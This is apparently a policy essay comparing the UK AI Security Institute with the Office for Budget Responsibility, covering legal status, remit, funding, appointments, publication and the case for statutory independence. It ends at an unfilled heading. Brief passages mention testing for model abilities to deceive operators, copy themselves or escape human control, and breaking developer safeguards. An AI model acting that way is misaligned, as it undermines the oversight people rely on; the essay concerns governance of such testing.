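# Should the UK's AI testing body be made independent? The AI Security Institute and the Office for Budget Responsibility compared

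## The AI Security Institute and the kinds of public body it could be

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and has no separate legal existence. Ministers set its budget and remit and can change both. The government could limit that control by modelling AISI on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster of the economy and the public finances, which ministers fund but cannot instruct on its findings. Whether that model would suit a body that tests AI depends partly on AISI's daily work and partly on what its current status means in law.

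### What the institute does

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI's primary role as testing new types of model before and after their release. Pre-deployment testing requires a developer to let outsiders examine an unreleased model.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described what the testers would look for. AISI was part of DSIT until July 2026. Some tests measure how much a model would help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Others try to break developers' safeguards, or look for abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. DSIT also listed harms to society, including manipulation and biased outputs, though ministers have since moved the emphasis towards security.

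The tests carry no legal consequence. DSIT wrote at the outset that AISI would not certify any system as safe, would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not be a regulator. AISI also has no general right of access, so it can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but as Rough notes, the government has not introduced that legislation.

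Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such a finding matters to a minister deciding how quickly to strengthen the defences of hospitals and councils, and it would be unwelcome to one who had just said there was plenty of time.

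AISI also does its own research on safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage a model can do if alignment fails). It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It funds work elsewhere too, and in October 2024 it invited researchers in universities, companies and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each.

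AISI also advises government. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the speed of AI development. AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website the next day, after Burnham had read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham told the MPs that he would make the letter public that afternoon, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he asked AISI to publish it. Burnham wanted this warning heard, but an argument about independence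 also has to deal with cases where a minister would rather keep an equally frank warning private.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. The then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced it, and the government committed an initial £100 million. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, called it a "government start-up" and the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

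In November 2023, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce since June, stayed on as chair. The new institute took over the research and testing, while policy officials in DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities. Separate teams now handled testing and promotion, but under the same ministers. DSIT also said it would continue the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual sum for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

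Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's present name to Parliament in February 2025 in his statement *AI Security Institute* (2025). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when Burnham's government broke up DSIT and set out the new arrangement in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI's creation, renaming and transfer did not require an Act of Parliament.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, as its GOV.UK page states. In October 2026, AISI's own website still described it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the same description appeared at the foot of the page carrying the directors' letter on 30 November. That description is out of date, since GOV.UK's entry for DSIT now says that the department "existed until 2026".

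### What a directorate is in law

Until the move, AISI was formally a directorate of DSIT, which means a division of the department, staffed by civil servants and overseen by ministers. The closest category in the official rulebook, the Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* (2016), is an "office or taskforce". A minister can set one up without legislation, and can appoint its head or leave that to an official. The Cabinet Office expected these units to usually last less than three years, and AISI has lasted longer, counting from the start of the taskforce.

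Three legal facts follow from this status.

The first is that AISI has no separate legal personality. It cannot own property, employ people, make contracts or go to court in its own name. If an agreement between AISI and a developer is legally binding on the British side, it binds the government.

The second concerns who takes its decisions. Under the *Carltona* principle, named after a wartime case, British courts treat what a civil servant decides on a minister's behalf as the minister's own decision. The High Court restated the principle in *Forsey, R (on the application of) v The Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court* (2017). It said that ministers have far too many functions to exercise personally, so suitably qualified officials exercise them, and "the decision of such an official is that of the minister". The court added that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", not as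 a delegate. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a set of seminar notes by barristers, quotes the Supreme Court making the same point.

The principle concerns the exercise of a minister's powers. Testing a model does not involve using those powers, so no court would treat a measurement of its hacking skill as the minister's own. But the department decides which model to test next, whether to publish, and what to leave out for security reasons, and AISI's researchers have no separate legal standing to make those decisions against the minister's wishes.

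Third, MPs who wanted to protect AISI's budget would have no separate vote in which to do so. Parliament votes each department a sum, known as its estimate, and an office inside a department is funded from that sum. According to the Cabinet Office, such an office does not produce its own accounts either; its income and spending appear in the department's.

Even so, AISI does not seem to work like an ordinary part of Whitehall. When ministers launched a sister body to study the economic effects of AI, they wrote in *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) that it would follow AISI's model of a specialist institute within government with "the autonomy needed to move at pace". AISI tells job applicants that it can operate like a startup. There is no reason to doubt either description, but this autonomy depends on ministers' permission, and it goes along with close ties to the centre of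 government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. Such a dual role is a good way to get technical findings to a prime minister quickly, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a body valued for its distance from him.

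### The other forms

In British government, an arm's-length body is a public body that ministers fund and answer for in Parliament but do not run from day to day. The department responsible for it is called its sponsor department, and the two usually publish a framework document, which sets out their agreement on money, appointments and reporting. The Cabinet Office sorts arm's-length bodies into three classes by how much freedom from ministerial control each body needs to do its job.

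An executive agency is a separately managed part of a department with its own chief executive. A non-departmental public body (NDPB) is outside the department and usually has its own board. A non-ministerial department is a government department that is not headed by a minister. The table compares these three classes with AISI's present form. The examples of the three classes come from the government's guidance page *Public bodies*.

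| Form | Separate legal personality? | Who appoints the head? | Who employs the staff? | Who can abolish it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate or office in a department | No | Minister or senior official | The Crown (civil servants) | Ministers | AISI |
| Executive agency | No | Minister, through a civil service appointment process | The Crown (civil servants) | Ministers, unless an Act requires it to exist | Met Office |
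| NDPB | Usually | Minister appoints the chair and board, and has a say on the chief executive | Usually the body itself (public servants outside the civil service) | Parliament, if an Act created it; otherwise usually ministers | Environment Agency |
| Non-ministerial department | Usually | Minister usually appoints the board, often after scrutiny by MPs | The Crown (civil servants) | Parliament, if an Act created it; otherwise ministers | Food Standards Agency |

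These bodies are also funded differently. An executive agency draws on its department's estimate, much as AISI does now. An NDPB usually receives grant in aid, a block of money from the department's estimate that it can spend as it chooses within broad limits. A non-ministerial department generally has its own estimate, so Parliament votes on its funding directly.

Becoming an executive agency would be a small change for AISI compared with becoming an NDPB. As an executive agency, it would gain its own accounts and a chief executive with a defined job, but it would remain legally part of the Cabinet Office, its staff would remain civil servants, and the minister would still set policy. If it became an NDPB, its staff would normally have to leave the civil service. The Cabinet Office counted three NDPBs with Crown status that could employ civil servants, and advised against creating more like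 them.

A directorate's weakest protection is against abolition. Ministers could merge it into another team with an internal announcement. They can also dissolve a department without an Act of Parliament, but they need an Order in Council, a legal instrument formally made by the monarch on ministers' advice. The Select Committee on Public Administration's *Third Special Report* notes that such orders are subject to parliamentary scrutiny.

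A few bodies fall outside all three classes. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reports to Parliament and is not part of the government. A statutory office-holder, such as the Commissioner for Public Appointments, is a single person, with or without staff, who is given public functions by law. Both forms are more separate from ministers than most NDPBs are.

The labels are only a rough guide. Foster (2016), in *Tidying of the quangos?*, reported on a review for the Cabinet Office which found the classification system "difficult to understand" and "not fit for purpose". *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, gives the example of the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm, which the Cabinet Office reclassified as an executive agency in 2020 with no major change in its finances, governance or the way it worked. Two bodies in the same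 class can also have very different protection, depending on their founding documents.

The terms "NDPB" and "statutory body" describe different things, though people often assume that AISI must become one or the other. "NDPB" is an administrative class that the Cabinet Office assigns according to a body's distance from ministers. "Statutory" describes a body's legal basis, meaning that Parliament created it by an Act. The Environment Agency is both. The British Council is an NDPB whose legal basis is a royal charter, and some other NDPBs are companies under the Companies Act. The Food Standards Agency is statutory, but it is a non-ministerial department. In 2016 the Cabinet Office corrected a similar confusion, pointing out that a company can also be an arm's-length body.

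A proposal to "make AISI an NDPB" could mean a company that ministers set up, and could later wind up, without asking Parliament. A proposal to "put AISI on a statutory footing" could mean an Act that gives it duties but leaves it inside the Cabinet Office, since even an executive agency can have legislation behind it. Someone who wants a tester that ministers can neither instruct nor close on their own needs to ask for both separation from ministers and an Act, and to check that the Act's clauses provide those protections.

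### Why the OBR comes up, and two kinds of independence

The OBR has both, as a statutory NDPB. The government created it in 2010 and Parliament put it into law in 2011. Before the OBR existed, the Treasury produced the official forecasts, and the Chancellor had the final say on numbers that voters would use to judge the Chancellor's own budget. When the OBR took over the forecasts, ministers lost the power to tell the forecasters what to conclude. People cite the OBR as a model for AISI because AISI's position is somewhat similar. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI, AI strategy and the drive to get the civil service using AI, so the ministers who are counting on AI for growth also employ the people who report on its dangers. This gives ministers a motive to influence AISI's findings and outsiders a reason to discount reassuring ones, though it is not evidence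 that anyone has interfered.

The Institute for Government says that moving work out of central departments can help government recruit and keep specialists whom a general department might lose, and can give some functions a degree of independence. AISI has already had considerable success in recruiting and keeping specialists from inside a department, so the case for an OBR-style body rests mostly on independence. In this case, independence covers two separate relationships.

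Independence from ministers means being free to choose methods, reach findings and publish them without a minister's permission. Independence from developers means being free to do the same without permission from the companies whose models AISI tests. Politicians who call AISI independent often mean that it is independent from developers. When Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office described the service as "independent evaluation of their AI models". AISI is separate from those companies, but it is part of the government that was making the offer.

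Critics have also questioned the institute's independence from developers. When the institute changed its name in 2025, the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, called for safety evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle had just told Parliament that AISI's work was rooted in the strength of such partnerships. Both positions have force, because AISI cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's goodwill, but needing that goodwill gives it a reason to be tactful. Under the 2023 plans, companies were also expected to lend staff to AISI, which brings in knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere but ties the institute more closely to the companies.

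A testing body can be independent of ministers without being independent of AI developers. A company's own safety team, for example, takes its orders from the company. Private evaluators are more independent of both, but they still depend on developers for access. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's recent publication. No minister was involved, so a law against ministerial interference would not have prevented it. An Act modelled on the OBR's would free AISI from ministerial instructions about its findings, but developers would keep their current influence unless the Act also gave AISI the right to access models and publish what it found.

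## What ministers can change at the institute today

Ministers decide AISI's remit, its place in government, its funding, its senior appointments and whether its findings are published. Between February 2025 and November 2026 they used all five powers. They mostly acted in public and gave reasons, and they eventually gave AISI more money than they had planned.

### Remit and name

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed four priorities for testing in the paper that founded the institute in 2023, including societal impacts, which covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy. Ministers still seemed content with a broad remit in January 2025, when they agreed in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) to maintain and expand the institute's research, including its work on how society could withstand AI's effects. The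 plan was a response to recommendations the government had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. In it, ministers also said they intended to make the institute a statutory body, which they have not done.

A month later, on 14 February, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said AISI's work "won't change".

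Both statements could be true if AISI had been doing little on bias. Ian Hogarth, its chair, gave that reading some support when he said AISI had focused on security from the start. But the 2023 paper was the closest thing AISI had to a charter, and Kyle had removed part of one of the paper's four testing priorities. Even if no researcher's work changed that week, AISI now had less room to work on bias later.

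Kyle also added to the remit. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and AISI would assess frontier models alongside the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Ten days after Munich, Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and explained himself more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body. He kept loss of control within AISI's scope, citing the warning in that year's International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. His department would deal with bias outside AISI, through a competition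 for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems and through its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems do what their suppliers say).

The letter is also the plainest evidence that a minister has directed AISI's testing. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to be at the forefront of testing models of any origin, whether open or closed. The instruction was reasonable and, if anything, widened the range of models AISI would examine. But a later minister could use the same power to steer AISI away from a particular country's models, or from those of a company about to announce a large investment in Britain.

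Critics objected to the new remit on different grounds. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of AISI examining the security risks of using frontier models in defence, but feared that piecemeal or superficial checks, made in the name of security, would pass those models before they were ready. The journalist Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, quoted Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Birtwhistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope and, contrary to Kyle's claim, thought the narrowing was out of step with what the public wanted.

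Birtwhistle also said it was unclear whether anyone would deal with the harms that AISI had dropped. Kyle's letter partly answers this by naming the two programmes, but neither, as he described it, involved testing frontier models before release. Seventeen months later the government abolished the department that was running them.

Since then ministers have given AISI more to do. On 12 October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham made the institute's expertise available to other countries.

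Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. They recognise that this would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and would keep it out of research funding and out of leading the public sector's use of AI. At present, AISI's directors can raise the risk of overstretch with a minister who wants to add a task, but the minister makes the final decision. If an Act set AISI's remit, the directors could also cite the Act to oppose tasks outside it.

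### Location

Burnham's government announced on 22 July 2026 that it was breaking up DSIT. Science went to an enlarged business department and most digital policy went to the culture department. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI.

The official case for the change was mostly about growth. In the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the government argued that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" and should sit wherever they could have the most direct effect. The only reason it gave for moving AI strategy, AI adoption and AISI together was to bring about a "step change" in how government uses AI. That is a good reason to move an adoption team, but it has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

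AISI and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce both belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, part of the reorganised centre of government. The Taskforce shares a name with AISI's predecessor but has a different job. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity". It reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who is the most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister.

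The government took the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as its model, citing it as proof that an empowered unit answering to the Prime Minister can get extraordinary results. The comparison is a fair argument for speed, but the Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines, while a separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, judged whether they were safe. For AI, Narayan leads the taskforce that promotes adoption, and he also announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

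This overlap, and the conflict between promoting AI and testing it, existed before the reorganisation brought the promoters and testers closer to the Prime Minister. The February 2025 press release announcing AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy. Kyle was the minister responsible for both.

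The best-known criticism of the reorganisation came from the Institute for Government, where Heloise Dunlop called it a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She wrote that DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. Three departments would now have to work out who did what. She said such reorganisations could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, aligning salaries and lost productivity. She also doubted that centralising AI would speed up its adoption, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

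Dunlop was writing about the whole department, and most of her objections would still apply if AISI had been independent. A statutory AISI would also have needed a new sponsor department in July 2026, but its staff would have kept the same employer, and its contracts and accounts would have stayed with the same legal body.

### Money

AISI's funding has gone up and down, and the published figures are easy to misread because ministers often quote totals that include other programmes.

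The initial £100 million went to the taskforce, which had other jobs besides testing. The UK's June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, replaced DSIT's 2023 promise of steady annual funding with a figure of £240 million, part of more than £2 billion for AI. Most of the £2 billion was for computing power, British AI companies and skills.

In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published its research budgets to 2029/30. The £240 million for AISI would be spread evenly over four years at £60 million a year, down 9 per cent from £66 million in 2025/26. With inflation at 2 per cent, the last £60 million would buy about 6 per cent less than the first. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", while the models that AISI tests were improving quickly.

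A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published the week before the autumn Budget, announced an additional £120 million for AISI for testing, research and developing technical standards.

| Date | Source | AISI's own money | Conditions and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announcement | £100 million | Initial sum for the taskforce, before AISI existed |
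| November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The 2024/25 amount, every year to 2030 | Only if AISI could show a continuing need |
| June 2025 | UK government (Spending Review) | £240 million | Part of more than £2 billion for AI |
| October 2025 | DSIT | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | The four later years are the same £240 million, not new money |
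| October 2026 | HM Treasury (Budget package) | £120 million extra | No spending period given for this item |
| November 2026 | Prime Minister's Office | No separate figure | £500 million in total, including cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils |

AISI's £120 million is a little under a quarter of the £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office cited in November. The Treasury listed it with three other security items: £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. The four total £415 million, so at least £85 million of the £500 million must come from elsewhere. The Prime Minister's Office also referred to £200 million from the last Spending Review. That figure cannot include AISI's full settlement, which was £240 million. Adding any of these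 headline figures together would misrepresent AISI's budget.

The new money is still substantial, equal to half the four-year settlement. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

Ministers could take the money away about as easily. DSIT warned that its figures were only "a guide" and that it might move money between years or away from work that was not delivering. The department ceased to exist within nine months of that warning, and the fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention AISI's funding.

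An Act of Parliament would not necessarily make the institute's funding more secure. DSIT's warning applied equally to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder with its own Act, although DSIT planned to raise that agency's budget from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. The UK Space Agency, also on the list, was managed separately as an executive agency, but its parent department, DSIT, noted that it would absorb the agency in April 2026.

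### Senior appointments

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become both AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She was stepping back from her full-time roles because of personal circumstances. She would also take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

There is a good case for the double role. A taskforce that wants to put AI into hospitals and benefit offices needs someone who knows how the models fail, and Leung helped build the team that studies this. Her job there is to advise on security, which gives her a reason to raise problems that enthusiasts might miss. An adviser without ties to AISI would probably hear of a worrying result later and understand it less well. The new arrangement is also less of a conflict than the old one, in which she held a senior technical job at AISI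 while advising the Prime Minister on all of AI, including economic growth. When Narayan thanked her for that work, he mentioned both AISI and AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

An example shows the case against it. Suppose the Taskforce wants to use a new model to handle benefit claims, and AISI finds that a claimant can trick the model into revealing other people's records. The Taskforce has a reason to want that finding delayed or softened. AISI's vice-chair may already have advised the Taskforce on the project, and would now help to lead the body whose finding could stop it. She might handle this impeccably, but people outside government could not check. They would find it just as hard to trust the result if AISI had found nothing wrong.

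The Cabinet Office's announcement did not describe a selection process, a fixed term or any rule about when the vice-chair should stand aside. Ministers could publish a rule, without legislation, that she takes no part in AISI's decisions about systems on which she has advised the Taskforce. That would resolve most of the practical conflict while keeping her expertise available to both bodies. It would do less to remove the appearance of a conflict, because the same ministers would still choose who held both posts and could replace her.

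### Publication

DSIT wrote in its founding paper that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. Some discretion is unavoidable. A full account of how testers used a model to plan a biological attack would help an attacker, and developers would stop sharing unreleased models if the institute published their trade secrets. But the paper does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Because the institute has no separate legal standing, that decision ultimately belongs to the department.

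In practice AISI publishes a good deal on its own website, including worrying results. Ministers have also used their influence to get material published, most visibly when Burnham asked AISI to release its directors' letter of 29 November 2026. But if AISI leaves a result out of a report, readers cannot tell whether it did so to keep a dangerous method secret, to protect a company's confidential information or to spare a minister embarrassment.

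### Has anyone interfered with a finding?

There is no public evidence that a minister has suppressed or altered an AISI finding, and the critics have not alleged it. Khlaaf warned of shallow testing in future, Birtwhistle objected to a narrower scope, and Dunlop was concerned about the cost and confusion of reorganising a department.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, such as the lack of a legal right to see models or any power to halt their release. Ministers' control over AISI is not among the ten. The committee also held that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That is compatible with an independent tester, since ministers can decide what to do about a risk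 without controlling the tester's estimate of its size.

The clearest documented interruption to AISI's work came from the US government, so independence from British ministers would not have prevented it. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

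The decision on bias is harder to classify. It was lawful and public and changed no existing results, but it made AISI less likely to produce evidence on bias. Someone who thinks bias is among the serious risks of AI can reasonably count that as harm already done. Others will see an elected government setting priorities for a body with limited staff. Making AISI independent would not remove that disagreement, because somebody would still have to write its remit.

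The lack of evidence is more reassuring about serious interference than about milder kinds. Many of AISI's technical staff could easily find work elsewhere, so if ministers had ordered them to falsify results, someone would probably have resigned or told a journalist by now. Milder interference would not show up in the public record. A minister's office might ask for a gentler summary or hold a report back until after an investment announcement, and a team might drop a proposed test because it expected the minister to dislike it.

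So the argument for changing AISI's status has to rest mainly on the risk of future harm to the institute. That risk is greatest where ministers can act without the public knowing. A change of name, department or budget leaves a dated public document, and MPs can question the minister who made it, but a decision not to test a model or not to publish a result may leave no public record. Kyle's instruction about which models to test is publicly known because he chose to mention it in a letter.

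## How the Office for Budget Responsibility is built

Before 2010, a Chancellor could also influence the official economic forecast without leaving a public record. According to the Institute for Government's explainer *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, the Treasury's forecasts in those years were consistently too optimistic. Assuming slightly higher growth raises forecast tax revenue, which makes a tax cut or spending promise look affordable. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had chosen an assumption because they believed it or because the Chancellor needed it. The OBR's designers wanted to take the forecasting judgements away from ministers while leaving them in charge of tax and spending.

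### The interim office and its critics

The Conservative Party promised an Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in its 2010 manifesto. On 17 May, days after taking office, Chancellor George Osborne set up an interim OBR without legislation so that it could produce the forecasts for an emergency Budget on 22 June. Sir Alan Budd, a former chief economic adviser to the Treasury, led it with Geoffrey Dicks and Graham Parker. They worked in the Treasury building, and all eight of their staff were Treasury employees. At the busiest point, more than 100 officials from the Treasury, the tax authority (HM Revenue and Customs) and the Department for Work and Pensions worked on the forecast.

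Eight weeks after the launch, Budd, Dicks and Parker (2010), in *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility*, advised Osborne on a permanent body. They said "without reservation" that ministers had played no part in the forecasts, but acknowledged that working in the Treasury and relying on its resources had "raised doubts about our independence in some quarters". Economists and officials at a seminar on 17 June had already urged them to consider how employing Treasury civil servants would affect the OBR's actual or perceived independence. Budd's team could do little to dispel these doubts because their own word was the main evidence that nobody had interfered.

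One remedy was to give the OBR a complete forecasting department of its own, but Budd and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive. Most of the 100 officials worked on forecasts for only part of the year, and what they learned in their other work improved their forecasting. Some people at the seminar would have accepted a less accurate forecast in return for more independence. Budd's team considered a version of this in which the OBR would forecast only the overall totals, but thought the result might not fit with the government's estimates of each Budget measure's cost.

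Instead they recommended moving the core forecasting posts from the Treasury to the OBR, recruiting some outsiders, leaving the Treasury building, giving Parliament a role in appointments and establishing the OBR in law. They did not recommend a particular legal form and thought any of the usual ones could work, including an office or agency of the Treasury, if the OBR's governance, accountability and responsibilities were clear.

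The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, cared more about what kind of body the OBR would be. It wanted the OBR to have "the maximum independence possible" and to be a non-ministerial department. A non-departmental public body (NDPB) would receive its money through the Treasury's estimate, and the committee thought this would inevitably raise doubts about the OBR's independence.

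The government replied that November in HM Treasury's *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010). It agreed to give the committee a veto over the OBR's leaders, to appoint non-executive members, to write the core tasks and a right to information into the Act, and to show the OBR's funding separately in the Treasury's estimate. It also agreed that the OBR should hire its own staff and run its own communications.

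The government refused to make the OBR a non-ministerial department, mainly because it expected a staff of only about 20 and thought the overheads would be poor value. The committee had pointed to the UK Statistics Authority, a non-ministerial department that it said had 27 staff. HM Treasury answered that the authority's accounts also covered the Office for National Statistics and showed 3,302 full-time equivalent employees. The government also rejected proposals to let the OBR examine other parties' policies, to give it control of departments' forecasters at forecasting time, and to require by law a full review of the new arrangements within five years.

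### Where the rules are written

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lists four documents that define its rights and responsibilities. Parliament passed the first, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. The Treasury writes the second, currently the *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (HM Treasury, 2026), but a new version takes effect only when the House of Commons approves it. The third is the framework document, whose current version the Treasury drew up and agreed with the OBR (HM Treasury, 2019). The fourth is a memorandum of understanding, in which the OBR and the three departments it relies on most agree how to share information and coordinate each forecast.

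Ministers would find some of the OBR's protections much harder to remove than others.

| Protection | Where it is written | What it would take to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to forecast and report | Act, section 4 | A new Act |
| Discretion over methods and judgements | Act, sections 5 and 6 | A new Act |
| Bar on examining alternative policies | Act, section 5(3) | A new Act |
| Duty to publish | Act, section 8 | A new Act |
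| Right to government information | Act, section 9 | A new Act |
| Treasury Committee's veto | Act, Schedule 1, paragraphs 1 and 6 | A new Act |
| Non-executives' annual assessment | Act, Schedule 1, paragraphs 13 and 15 | A new Act |
| External review every five years | Act, Schedule 1, paragraph 16 | A new Act |
| Budget set at least three years ahead | Charter, paragraph 3.22 | A Commons vote on a new Charter |
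| Separate line in the Treasury's estimate | Government promise of 2010 | No legislation |
| Log of contacts with ministers' offices | Not in the Act or the Charter | No legislation |

### The main duty and the discretion to carry it out

Section 3 of the 2011 Act makes the OBR a separate legal person. Schedule 1 keeps it within the Crown and makes its staff civil servants, which is unusual for a non-departmental public body. Budd's team had suggested that employing civil servants would make it easier for people to move between the OBR and government departments.

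The OBR's main duty, under section 4, is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. At least twice a year it must forecast the economy and the public finances. Once a year it must check the accuracy of its past forecasts and analyse the longer-term outlook. It must also assess whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets, such as the current target of a day-to-day budget surplus in 2029-30. Every report must explain its main assumptions and the main risks.

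Section 4 is meant to stop a Chancellor who expects bad news from skipping a forecast. Ministers can still ask Parliament to change the duty. The government needed a clause in the Finance Act 2026 to cut the OBR's assessments of the fiscal targets from two a year to one. Kyle, by contrast, removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025 with an announcement.

Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it performs its duty, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial. This protects it from a Chancellor who asks for a more optimistic assumption. In November 2025, for example, the OBR lowered its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent without needing the Chancellor's approval. Schedule 1 also makes the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee personally responsible for the forecasts, which they may not delegate to staff.

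The Treasury can give the OBR guidance, which the OBR must follow, but section 6 limits this power. The guidance must be in the Charter and cannot cover the OBR's methods. To change it, the Treasury must publish a draft at least 28 days before putting the new Charter to Parliament. Ministers can therefore direct the OBR on some matters, but MPs and journalists will see the direction before it takes effect.

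The current Charter details the discretion that the Act gives the OBR. Under paragraph 4.4, the OBR decides its methods, its judgements, the content of its publications and its programme of extra research. It may ask the Treasury to comment on a draft but does not have to. Section 8 of the Act addresses the risk that someone holds back a finished report. It requires the OBR to publish every report it makes under its main duty, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury, all without needing anyone's permission.

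The Charter entitles the government to see the OBR's figures before publication, because the Chancellor needs the forecast to write the Budget. The Chancellor also chooses the date of each forecast, and the OBR requires at least ten weeks' notice. Under the original Act, a Chancellor could announce large tax cuts without asking for a forecast. Parliament closed that gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024.

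Catherine Walsh of Cardiff University thinks the OBR's discretion matters less than it appears to. In *How independent is the OBR, and why does it matter?* (2021), she writes that the OBR independently answers "a strict set of questions that the Treasury has pre-determined". The Treasury chooses the fiscal targets, and the OBR cannot replace them with better ones. This was deliberate, because the government and the Treasury Committee agreed in 2010 that setting targets was a political decision.

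Walsh's description fits the twice-yearly forecasts better than the rest of the OBR's work. The OBR's main duty is broad, and according to HM Treasury's explanatory notes to the Act, guidance in the Charter cannot change the duty's substance. In July 2025 the OBR used this latitude to examine what climate change and the state pension could cost the public finances, although the government had not set a target for either.

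### The bar on alternative policies

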